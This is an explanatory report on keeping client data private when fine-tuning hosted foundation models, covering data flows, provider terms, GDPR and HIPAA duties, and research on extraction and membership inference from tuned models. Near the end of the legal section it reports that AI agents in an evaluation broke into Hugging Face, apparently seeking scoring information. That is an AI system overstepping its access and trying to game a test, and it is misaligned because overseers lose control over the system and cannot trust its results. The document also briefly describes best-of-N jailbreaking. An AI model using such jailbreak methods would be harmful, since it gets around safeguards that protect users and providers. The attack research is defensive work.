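# Keeping client data private when fine-tuning a hosted foundation model

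## What happens to data in hosted fine-tuning

A foundation model is a large neural network that a company trains on a broad body of text so that the model can draft, summarise, classify and answer questions in almost any field. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller set of examples from one line of work. A hospital might fine-tune a model to draft notes in the hospital's format, and an insurer might fine-tune one to sort claims into the insurer's categories. Training a large model takes hardware that few organisations own, and some developers never release their models' weights, the numbers that determine what a model does. Many organisations therefore buy hosted fine-tuning. The client, which owns the examples, sends them to the provider, which hosts the model. The provider runs the training on its machines and then answers queries with the tuned model.

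The most useful training examples for a job are usually records of that job, and these are often private. In hosted fine-tuning, they can leak to the company that hosts the training, including its staff, and to anyone who breaks into its systems or legally compels it to hand over data. They can also leak through the tuned model to people who query it or hold a copy of its weights, because a model can repeat passages from its training examples.

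A measure that stops one of these leaks may not stop the other. If the provider trains inside a sealed processor that its own staff cannot read, the staff never see the records, but the finished model may still reproduce them when prompted. If the provider instead adds noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the model, the model's users learn little about any one patient, but the provider still receives every record.

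### Two cases and the parties to them

Two invented cases show how the risks can differ. In the first, a hospital group has 50,000 discharge notes (the summaries that doctors write when a patient goes home) from 8,000 patients, and wants a model that drafts the note from the chart. The average patient appears in about six notes, so a protection that hides one note can leave the patient exposed through the other five. In the second, the maker of a keyboard app wants better next-word suggestions on 100,000 phones. The best training examples are the messages people type, which are stored on the phones, and the app maker may not want to hold them at all.

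The people whose data is in the records, such as patients or typists, usually have no account with the provider and cannot see the fine-tuning job. The client has to consider its own staff's access to the data as well as that of the provider's staff. The provider may also rent storage from a cloud host. According to *Secure Training* by Fireworks, which tunes and serves models for clients, the company keeps uploaded datasets in Google's cloud storage. The model's developer may be a separate company from the provider. Microsoft, for example, hosts OpenAI's models in its own data centres and does not give OpenAI access to clients' training data.

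The users of the tuned model are another group. At the hospital, they are clinicians, who already have a right to see many of the notes, but not all. The keyboard's users are the public, and if the model runs on the phone, every user also has its weights. Outsiders, such as thieves or a litigant with a court order, can gain access through any of the other parties.

### What training does to the weights

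A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. At every position it computes a probability for each possible next token. The training program then computes a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the example. If a note reads "discharged on apixaban" and the model gave the drug's name a probability of 0.02 (treating the name as one token), the loss is about 3.9. At a probability of 0.6, it would be about 0.5.

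The gradient is the list of numbers saying how each weight should change to fit the examples better. Strictly, each number gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, so the program moves the weights the opposite way:

W ← W − ηG

Here W is a matrix of weights, G is its gradient and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over many batches of examples.

A fine-tuning update doesn't separate the hospital's style from a patient's facts. If a note opens with a name and an address, the update that improves the model's formatting also makes that address more probable after that name. The gradient is computed from the note, and parts of the note can be recovered from it, so sending gradients instead of text doesn't by itself keep the data private.

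Full fine-tuning changes every weight. A single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million of them, and a large model has hundreds of matrices. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that leaves the original matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin ones beside it:

W = W₀ + BA

With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, 1/128 as many as the full matrix. Their product is 4,096 by 4,096, so it can be added to W₀ entry by entry. It can shift the layer's output in only 16 independent directions, but this is often enough to teach a format or a narrow task. B usually starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original before the first training step.

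The trained A and B matrices from all the layers make up the adapter. A rank-16 adapter on 128 matrices of this size has 16.8 million weights and takes up about 34 megabytes at two bytes each. Since W₀ never changes, all the information training extracted from the 50,000 notes is in that file. The client therefore knows what to guard and delete, but anyone with access can copy the file in seconds.

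### One job, from file to query

One run of the hospital's job creates these copies:

| Step | What exists afterwards | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A file of prompt and answer pairs, plus a held-back test file | The client's data staff |
| Upload | The training file, in the provider's storage or the client's own cloud storage | Account holders at the client, the provider, any cloud host |
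| Training | Readable tokens and gradients in the memory of the provider's processors | The provider, while the job runs |
| Checkpoints | Snapshots of the weights, sometimes with extra training state | Members of the client's project, the provider |
| Finished model | An adapter, or a full set of tuned weights | As for checkpoints, plus anyone who receives a download |
| Queries | New prompts, answers and logs of both | Users, the provider, in some cases its human reviewers |

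The hospital's data staff first export the notes from the record system to a text file, with one example per line. Each line pairs a prompt (the diagnoses, drugs and test results of one stay) with the answer the model should give (the note the doctor wrote). This first copy is easy to overlook and may sit in a folder without the record system's access rules. It may also be larger than necessary. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones and adding more only if those help. A hospital that tries this may find that most of its notes don't need to leave its own systems.

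Providers differ most in how they handle the upload. In OpenAI's worked example, the file has no expiry date, so it stays until somebody deletes it. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* describes keeping the training files for Bedrock, Amazon's model service, in a storage bucket that the client controls. The bucket is still on Amazon's machines. Fireworks gives clients three options. They can upload the dataset to storage that Fireworks manages. They can leave it in their own bucket, where Fireworks reads it during training and keeps no copy. Or they can run the training program themselves, convert the text to tokens on their own machines and send the tokens to Fireworks in batches.

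Sending tokens in that last arrangement doesn't hide the client's content, since anyone with the model's token list can turn the numbers back into text. Fireworks acknowledges that its trainer receives the content this way. Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines Lab, has a similar design. The client keeps its dataset and training program, and the program calls Tinker's machines to compute gradients and update weights. The provider receives the notes in all of these arrangements, but they differ in how long the provider holds the notes, and therefore in how much a thief could find there a month later.

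A client can often hold the encryption key for its stored files, which protects the data if a disk is stolen and lets the client cut off access afterwards. But in ordinary hosted training, the provider must still decrypt the examples to train on them. The training job may read them many times. OpenAI's worked example makes ten passes, or epochs, through a tiny file in about 15 minutes.

During fine-tuning, the provider saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's weights. OpenAI creates a full checkpoint at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three. It says this lets the client go back to an earlier one if the model improves early and then starts to memorise the dataset. Keeping them is a drawback for privacy, because a client that picks the second-to-last checkpoint for its clinicians still has in its account the last one, which has memorised more of the data.

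Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* describes three kinds of Tinker checkpoint, used for resuming training, answering queries and downloading. A checkpoint for resuming training stores running averages computed from past gradients as well as the weights, so it holds more information derived from the client's records than the weights alone. Tinker keeps each checkpoint until the client deletes it or a time limit set by the client expires.

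The provider stores the finished model, even where it did not store the training file. Amazon keeps the custom model in a storage bucket that Amazon controls. Microsoft lets clients delete but not download models that it tunes from its catalogue and serves on shared machines. Tinker's clients can download their models, but the provider's controls don't apply to the downloaded copies.

Access within the client's organisation can be wider than intended. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Data Model & Permissions*, work that a client does not assign to a project goes into a default project, where every member of the organisation can initially read the checkpoints. At the hospital, that could include people who are not allowed to open any patient's chart. OpenAI's *Checkpoints* explains that a client's administrator can share a tuned model with the organisation's other projects. Microsoft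 lets a client copy a tuned model to another region, and the copy remains after the original is deleted.

Access can also extend beyond the organisation, because the owner of a Tinker training run can publish a checkpoint for other Tinker users to load. According to Thinking Machines Lab's documentation, projects still could not be made public in July 2026, so a client that set its policy then should review it.

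Queries give the provider new private data, because each time a clinician asks for a draft, the prompt contains the chart of a patient who may not appear in the training file. By default, OpenAI logs prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Approved clients can get zero data retention, which means OpenAI promises not to store inputs and outputs after answering, but this does not cover the uploaded training file or the fine-tuning job. A hospital that asks only "do you keep our data?" could therefore get a truthful no about its queries while the provider still has all 50,000 training notes. At Microsoft, authorised employees may read prompts and answers that its abuse monitoring has flagged.

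### Who sells the service now

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning in August 2023, and thousands of organisations used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. It is now closing the service. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed it to organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job. On July 2, it did the same for those that had not queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining clients will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

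Existing fine-tuned models remain available only as long as their base models do. Tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" variants shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* had set an October 23, 2026 shutdown for several other tuned models, including versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

OpenAI's withdrawal of its fine-tuning service also creates privacy risks. Clients can query their fine-tuned models by name but don't receive the weights, so a client that wants the same behaviour elsewhere has to train again, which usually means sending the same records to a second company. The closing timetable doesn't include deletion of the old training files, so clients have to delete them themselves.

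Microsoft is the main option for clients who want to stay with OpenAI's models. Under the schedule in place in June 2026, existing customers can train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027 and use the resulting models until October 2027. New customers can train them only until the base models retire, which is scheduled for October 2026. In May 2026, Microsoft also moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, in which a grader scores the model's own answers, from preview to general availability with restricted access. Amazon's guidance from September 2025 covers fine-tuning on Bedrock, and Google has sold tuning of its Gemini models through its cloud platform. Both companies change their lists of models often, so a client should confirm the current list before preparing any data.

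Much of the rest of the market fine-tunes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker began with 14 of them and has since added more than 20, ranging from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters (*One Year of Tinker*, 2026). Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers tuning of Qwen, GLM and Kimi, three Chinese model families. Fireworks competes for the same clients, and Nebius sells both LoRA and full fine-tuning. In May 2026, Microsoft's tuning list had four open-weight models in preview, including Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

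This shift matters more to the hospital than the loss of any one vendor. When the model it wanted was available only on OpenAI's machines, the hospital had to send its notes there or stop the project. With an open-weight model, it can switch providers and keep the same base model, or fine-tune the model on its own hardware without sending the notes to anyone.

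## Checking the provider's terms and the legal duties

A hospital that uploads patient notes relies largely on the provider's promises, because it usually can't see what the provider does with them. Some confidential-computing processors can supply technical proof that the operator can't read the data, but ordinary hosted training doesn't use them. Reading the terms early can still rule out a provider before anyone prepares a training file.

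For example, the *Service Terms of Use* (last updated in January 2026) for Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service, forbid clients to upload health information, financial information, or anything they should know is from or about children under 13. The hospital would need to negotiate an enterprise agreement, which overrides the standard terms where the two conflict. The keyboard maker could also break the standard terms, since children probably use some of its 100,000 phones.

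### Questions to put to the provider

A client should ask at least these questions:

- Does the provider use the data for any training other than the client's own job?
- How long does it keep the training files, the checkpoints and the finished model?
- Who can read them, at the provider and at the companies it works with?
- Who holds the encryption keys?
- What metadata does it collect (data about the client's use of the service, such as times, account names and volumes)?

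Providers tend to spread the answers over several documents. For Bedrock, a client needs at least AWS's *Encryption of custom models* and AWS's *Data protection*. For Google, the place to start is Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. The published terms of five providers give these answers:

| Provider | Other training | How long it keeps files and models | Who can read data | Encryption keys | Metadata |
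|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None unless the client opts in | Files and jobs until the client deletes them | Staff may review some flagged queries | OpenAI's, with a client-held option | Account and end-user details, billing, usage statistics, answer templates |
| AWS (Bedrock) | None | No training file after the job; AWS stores the finished model | Not the model's developer | AWS's, or the client's | Timestamps and account IDs; tags and names may enter billing logs |
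| Google Cloud | None without permission | Published limits cover queries; ask about tuning files | Google may log prompts to detect abuse | Google's only, for stored query caches; ask about tuning files | Token counts and response times, at least for OpenAI's models |
| Microsoft | None without permission | Until the client deletes them | Authorised staff, for flagged queries; not OpenAI | Microsoft's, plus an optional client key | Pass or fail result of the tuned model's safety test |
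| Thinking Machines Lab (Tinker) | None, but it may use anonymised data for its own purposes | As long as the service needs them; checkpoints until deletion or expiry | Staff may review content for compliance | Ask who holds them | Usage and diagnostic data, for any lawful purpose |

All five providers promise not to train their own models on a client's files by default, so the main thing to check is the exceptions. At OpenAI, an account owner can opt in to sharing fine-tuning data for all projects or selected ones, so a hospital should check that nobody has turned this setting on.

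In its main terms, Thinking Machines Lab promises not to use a client's content to improve its technology. But the attached data agreement lets the company anonymise personal data and use the result for its own purposes, and the main terms don't override that agreement on personal data. Discharge notes are hard to anonymise, and the hospital would have no say in how the company did it. The hospital should ask the company to remove the anonymisation clause.

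AWS makes the strongest promise about retention, saying that Bedrock stores none of the training file once the job is finished. AWS also advises clients to filter out confidential data before training, because the tuned model might repeat it. If clients have already trained on such data by mistake, AWS advises them to delete the model and start again.

A client also needs to check what happens to its data when the contract ends. Tinker gives a client 30 days to export its content, after which the company may delete what remains but doesn't commit to doing so. The client can ask in writing for the company to destroy confidential material and certify that it has done so, but routine backups are exempt.

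Besides protecting against stolen disks, supplying the encryption key for a Bedrock model lets a client see in AWS's activity log when Bedrock requests to use the key. The client can also withdraw Bedrock's permission, which makes the model unreadable to the service. It can't audit the use of AWS's own keys, which are the default. On Azure, tuned models that are already deployed keep answering queries after the client withdraws its key, until it deletes the deployments, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest*.

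Metadata can also contain private information. A "structured output schema" is the template of field names that a client wants answers to follow. OpenAI counts it as system data, which it may process and store outside the region the client has chosen, so the hospital shouldn't put anything about a patient in it. AWS gives a similar warning about tags and name fields. If the hospital named a training job after a patient, that name could end up in a billing log.

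Finally, the client should ask what it can recover if the provider breaks a promise. Tinker's standard terms cap liability at $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is more, except in cases of gross negligence, fraud, wilful misconduct or breaches of the law. Outside those exceptions, a hospital that had spent $2,000 on tuning could recover at most $2,000, far less than the cost of notifying 8,000 patients.

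### What zero data retention leaves out

OpenAI's zero data retention covers ordinary text queries but not training files, fine-tuning jobs or batch jobs. If the hospital tests its tuned model by sending 1,000 charts as a batch, a second file of patient data stays in its account until someone deletes it.

Even the queries it covers can leave some data with OpenAI. OpenAI may keep encrypted numbers computed from a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that processed it, to answer repeated prompts faster. It also keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review.

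Google's Gemini models cache inputs and outputs for up to 24 hours by default. A client that wants zero retention has to turn caching off, leave request logging off and, on one of Google's interfaces, change a storage setting that is on by default. These conditions cover queries, caches and logs, but don't set a deletion date for a tuning file. In an older paper, Google Cloud said that what a model learns from a client's data stays in an added layer, the adapter, within the client's own instance. That statement covers only the adapter, so the hospital still has to ask when the notes used for tuning will be deleted.

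An approval from one host may not apply at another. A client with OpenAI's approval for zero retention has to apply again if it uses OpenAI's flagship models through Google. Until OpenAI approves the new request, Google by default stores logs of prompts and answers in the United States for up to 30 days, which a European hospital might not expect.

Once Microsoft has approved a client's request to turn off storage for abuse monitoring, the client can confirm the change in its account, where an entry called "ContentLogging" appears with the value "false". The client should keep a copy of this entry, but the setting covers only prompts and answers. The uploaded training file stays until the client deletes it.

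### The 2026 dispute over query logs

The main public argument about retention in 2026 was about the retention of queries, and it didn't change how long any provider keeps a training file. It matters to a hospital choosing a model because its clinicians would send a patient's chart with every request.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the rule applies wherever those models are offered, including the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. In April, AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* had said that Bedrock didn't store clients' inputs and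 outputs, but the June change made that out of date for these models.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. An espionage or extortion campaign may span many sessions and accounts. A system that checks each request and then discards it will miss these patterns. It is also hard to tell a real employee from someone using a stolen password without a record of how the account is normally used.

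By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* gave a limit of two years for flagged text.

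Many customers objected anyway. CX Today reported that Microsoft effectively restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, published by Tom's Hardware in September, described companies limiting which models their staff could use and for which tasks. The article drew on reporting by The Information. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, Forlini (2026) quoted an adviser to such companies who called their response an "almost allergic reaction".

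Some critics objected to more than the 30 days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that companies not only pay for AI but also have to reveal their knowledge to make it useful. Alex Karp of Palantir gave a similar warning. Both men sell AI products to the same companies, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business clients' data unless the client agrees. They do collect metadata, though, and Tom's Hardware found little public detail about what it contains.

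Regulated companies had a more specific objection, which is the closest to the hospital's position. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that a firm has to notify its own customers and update contracts when it adds another holder of its data. Some firms also work under rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. These rules usually don't allow access by a reviewer at an AI company, even if that access is carefully logged.

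On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which the client's prompts and answers stay in storage that the client controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores them, encrypted with keys that only the client holds. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related interactions. If they find any, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the problem but doesn't receive the text. The client gets the full alert and can share the text if it wants to contest a decision.

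OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that checking requests one at a time isn't enough, but disagreed about whether the provider has to retain the text. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic called retention essential but conceded that it would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow.

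Anthropic then adopted a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it says it developed with more than 100 customers. A client can keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the client's staff, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026. In November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule still applied by default to the new Claude Fable 5.2. Eligible clients could meanwhile use that model with zero retention for internal applications, under an arrangement that Anthropic may withdraw.

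OpenAI's promise has exceptions too. It may make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular clients if it tells them in writing beforehand. It may then keep their text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, which its staff can't review unless the law requires it. Where it sees a severe risk, it may instead keep text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. The hospital should ask which arrangement would apply to its account. Under every arrangement, the text is readable while the model processes it.

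### Court orders and break-ins

A court can order a provider to keep data that it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. Days later, the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, an account by the law firm Duane Morris.

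The Decoder reported that the court order covered conversations in the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, including ones that users had already deleted. It also covered companies that used OpenAI's API, unless they had a zero-retention agreement. Zero retention therefore protected queries from the order in a way that OpenAI's usual deletion after 30 days did not.

In October 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save new logs, effective September 26. Some of the logs it had already saved remained. In an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI said the newspaper was still demanding a set of user data from April to September 2025. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from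 the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. In March 2026, the same judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The preservation order concerned output logs, but a court could also order a provider to keep a training file that is still in a client's account. The client's best protection is to delete the file as soon as the job is done. The client can also ask for a clause like the one in Tinker's terms, which requires the provider to warn the client, where the law allows, before it is compelled to disclose data, and to cooperate if the client seeks to protect that data.

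Contracts don't stop intruders either. In November 2024, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and serving models. The first let someone who could run a custom training job gain wider permissions and reach other data in the client's project. The second involved a poisoned model, which a client's developer might download from a public site and deploy. An attacker could then use it to copy the project's other tuned models, including their adapters. Google fixed both flaws. A thief who copied the hospital's 34-megabyte adapter might be able to recover parts of some notes without the training file.

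In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies store models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the evaluation was scored, but this doesn't establish whether they reached customers' private data. A client that kept private datasets or adapters there should ask Hugging Face for its account's access records.

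### Controller and processor under the GDPR

A European hospital also has duties that no contract can pass to the provider. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. In hosted fine-tuning, the hospital is normally the controller and the provider is the processor. Tinker's data agreement assigns the roles this way.

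Article 28 requires a written contract between the controller and the processor. The processor must act only on the controller's documented instructions, keep the data secure, bind its staff to confidentiality and get permission before bringing in other processors. It must also help with patients' requests, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If it uses the data for its own purposes, it legally counts as a controller for that use. Tinker's anonymisation clause could raise this problem, because anonymising personal data is a use of it.

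The GDPR gives health data extra protection. Article 9 prohibits its use unless an exception applies, such as providing care, managing a health service or having the patient's explicit consent. The hospital already relies on one of these when its doctors write notes. Training a model is a further use, so the hospital has to show that an exception covers that as well. Because the training uses health data on a large scale, Article 35 also requires the hospital to assess the risks in writing before it starts.

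If the provider is outside Europe, the hospital also needs a legal basis for transferring the data. Many providers use standard clauses approved by the European Commission, and Tinker's agreement includes them. Choosing European storage helps, but the hospital should check that the option covers fine-tuning as well as queries.

If there is a breach, the provider must tell the hospital without undue delay. The hospital has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The hospital should ask the provider to commit to reporting breaches within a set number of hours.

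### When the tuned model is itself personal data

The GDPR clearly covers the 50,000 notes. It is less clear whether the GDPR covers an adapter trained on them, because an adapter is a file of numbers with no patient's name in it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed the question in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024.

The board rejected the idea that storing numbers rather than text always makes a model anonymous. A model built to give out information about the people in its training data contains personal data. Any other model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in its training data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

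The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average isn't enough. Suppose the hospital's model reveals a real diagnosis for one patient in 8,000 when someone types in the patient's name. The average rate is 0.0125%, but the model fails the test for that patient. Rare diseases and unusual names make such cases more likely.

A hospital that wants to call its adapter anonymous needs evidence. The board told regulators to look at the documentation, how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether the training method limited memorisation, and how well the model resisted known attacks. If the documentation is inadequate, a regulator may find that the controller has failed in its duty of accountability.

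If the adapter is personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis for storing and using it, patients may have rights over it, and the hospital may have to report its theft as a breach. If the adapter is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, but still applies to the original notes and to every chart that a clinician sends. The opinion doesn't cover the special rules for health data, so a hospital can't treat it as complete guidance.

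In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data may or may not be personal data for a recipient, depending on whether that recipient can realistically identify the people in it. If the hospital replaces names with codes and keeps the list linking them, the notes remain personal data for the hospital, which still has to tell patients who receives them. A provider might argue that the notes aren't personal data in its hands, but that is difficult when they are free text full of dates, places and family details.

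In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar definition to the GDPR, along with new provisions on using personal data to train AI. A hospital should check the proposal's status before relying on it.

### HIPAA and the business associate agreement

In the United States, the main law on patient information is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). A provider that handles identifiable patient information for a hospital is the hospital's business associate, and the two must sign a business associate agreement before the upload. The agreement sets out what the provider may do with the information and requires the provider to protect it, report breaches, bind subcontractors to the same terms and, where feasible, return or destroy all the information when the agreement ends.

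Encryption doesn't remove this requirement. Under the US health department's guidance on cloud computing, a company that stores encrypted patient data is a business associate even if it has no decryption key. The agreement gives the hospital control over anonymisation, because a business associate may strip identifiers from the data for its own use only if the agreement allows it.

A signed agreement may not cover the whole service. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company offers agreements to healthcare customers of its API, but these cover only eligible services, which exclude live web search, for example. Anthropic likewise has a separate list of the configurations in which healthcare customers can use its most capable models. The hospital should get written confirmation that its agreement covers file storage, fine-tuning jobs and queries to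 the tuned model.

HIPAA also generally limits a disclosure to the minimum necessary for its purpose. If a trial shows that 2,000 notes are enough for the model to learn the hospital's format, the hospital will struggle to justify sending all 50,000.

A business associate must tell the hospital about a breach no later than 60 days after discovering it, and many hospitals negotiate a much shorter limit. The hospital must notify the patients, and if 500 or more are affected, it must also notify the health department within 60 days. In January 2025, the department proposed stricter security rules, including encryption in nearly all cases and yearly written proof of a business associate's safeguards. The hospital should check whether these rules have become final.

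HIPAA has no specific test for when a model counts as patient information. If someone can recover a patient's details from the adapter, the cautious course is to protect it the same way as the notes. The business associate agreement should then list the adapter and every checkpoint among the items the provider must return or destroy.

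## What a fine-tuned model reveals about its training data

Whether an adapter counts as personal data depends largely on what someone could learn from it. Researchers measure this with two kinds of attack. In extraction, an attacker gets the model to output text from its training data, such as a patient's phone number. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record uses the model's behaviour to judge whether that record was in the training data. Membership inference can cause harm even though the attacker gains no new text. For example, if a hospital tuned a model only on notes from its HIV clinic, confirming that a patient's note was in the training data shows that the patient attended the clinic.

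### Why tuned models remember more

A base model trains on a huge body of text and sees most passages only a few times, so no single passage has much influence on the weights. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples and often repeats them several times. Each repetition of an example pushes the weights in roughly the same direction, and there is less other text to dilute the effect.

Suppose training raises the probability of "apixaban" after "discharged on" from 0.02 to 0.6. Once a token's probability exceeds 0.5 (a loss below about 0.69), no other token can be more probable, so a program that always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) is certain to output the drug's name. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *How LoRA Remembers?* that a model's average loss on a passage poorly predicts whether it can recite the passage. Even when the average is low, a single token with a probability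 below 0.5 can make the rest of the output wrong. Conversely, a model with a high average loss on a note can still recite a phone number from it, because the number is only a few tokens long.

Training on the same data more than once can make it much easier to tell which documents the data included. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports an attack on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, after all its weights were tuned on news articles. At a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 1% of the articles that weren't in the training data, the attack correctly flagged 54.1% of the training articles after one pass and 90.2% after three.

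Dataset size also affects how well the attack works. Ilić and colleagues also tuned a smaller Qwen model with LoRA on 10,000, 50,000 and 250,000 Wikipedia passages, and the attack's AUC fell from 0.870 to 0.797 and then to 0.724. AUC is the chance that the attack scores a random training passage above a random other passage (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). If the hospital sends 2,000 notes instead of 50,000, it protects the patients it leaves out, but the model may memorize more about the ones it includes.

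An adapter's small size doesn't prevent this. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits of information, so the numbers of all 8,000 patients would fit in 33 kilobytes, a thousandth of the 34-megabyte adapter. Training stores data less efficiently than that, but it can still store a lot. Xu and colleagues deliberately trained adapters to memorise a phone book. With Qwen3-8B, a rank-16 adapter recalled 84.8% of the entries exactly, and a rank-64 adapter recalled all of them. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 37.8% and 59.3%, so adapters of the same rank can store very different amounts in two models of the same size.

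### Extraction: the Enron test

An attacker can attempt extraction just by sending prompts and reading the answers. The usual method is to enter the beginning of a training passage and see whether the model continues it correctly. It works best when the attacker knows the exact words that come before the secret.

In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (December 2025), Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine tested whether models would reproduce phone numbers from the emails they were tuned on. The emails came from Enron, the energy company whose staff emails became public after its collapse. The researchers mixed 2,000 emails that contained phone numbers with 14,500 others. Of the 2,000, 1,000 appeared once in the training file, and 250 each appeared two, three, four and five times. The researchers tuned two small open-weight models for three passes, using LoRA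 at rank 16. They then prompted each model with the text before a phone number and counted a success only if every digit was right.

| Model | 1 copy in the file | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Training made three passes over the file, so an email with one copy went through training three times and an email with five copies went through 15 times. Removing duplicates would therefore have helped, but at least a third of the numbers would still have been recoverable.

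An attacker who gets a phone number this way doesn't know whether it is real, but the probability the model assigns to it helps show whether it is. When Al Sahili and colleagues ranked the numbers by this probability, correct ones scored above wrong ones about 91% of the time. More elaborate scores did little better. This check requires token probabilities as well as text, but an attacker could also check a number by calling it.

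The experiment's published rates don't show how many of the numbers the models could have produced before tuning. The Enron emails have been public for years, so both models may have seen some of them already. The rates rose steeply with repetition, which suggests that the models learned most of the numbers during tuning, but the full 33.5% and 44.8% probably shouldn't count as leaks from the tuning file.

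### Telling a leak from a guess

Such comparisons matter, Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, because a match between a model's output and its training data doesn't always prove memorisation, which is a property of the weights, or extraction, which is a property of the output. The match may be a common phrase, or the prompt may have revealed the answer. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call it extraction.

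Most of what a hospital wants to protect is short. A random ten-digit number is still hard to guess, so a match on one is good evidence that the model learned it from the training data. A surname is much easier to guess, so the hospital needs to run the same prompts on the untuned model and compare the results. It should also ignore cases where the model repeats a name that was in the prompt.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues at a Munich university hospital tested models before and after tuning them on 26,306 real German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans (*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, 2026). They prompted each model with the 50 tokens before a person's name. Llama 3.2 1B produced one correct name before tuning and one after. When the prompt also included the name's first letter, the count was 25 before tuning and 91 after, but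 each count included only 15 different names. Gemma 3 12B produced 51 correct names before tuning and 40 after. If the team hadn't tested the untuned model, they could have attributed all 40 to tuning.

The tuned models may still have learned names. The team also counted any name from the dataset, even in the wrong place. For Llama 3.2 3B, that count rose from 945 to 4,803, and the number of different names rose from 558 to 1,236. A clinician who saw one of these names in a draft might not know whose it was, but it could still belong to a real patient.

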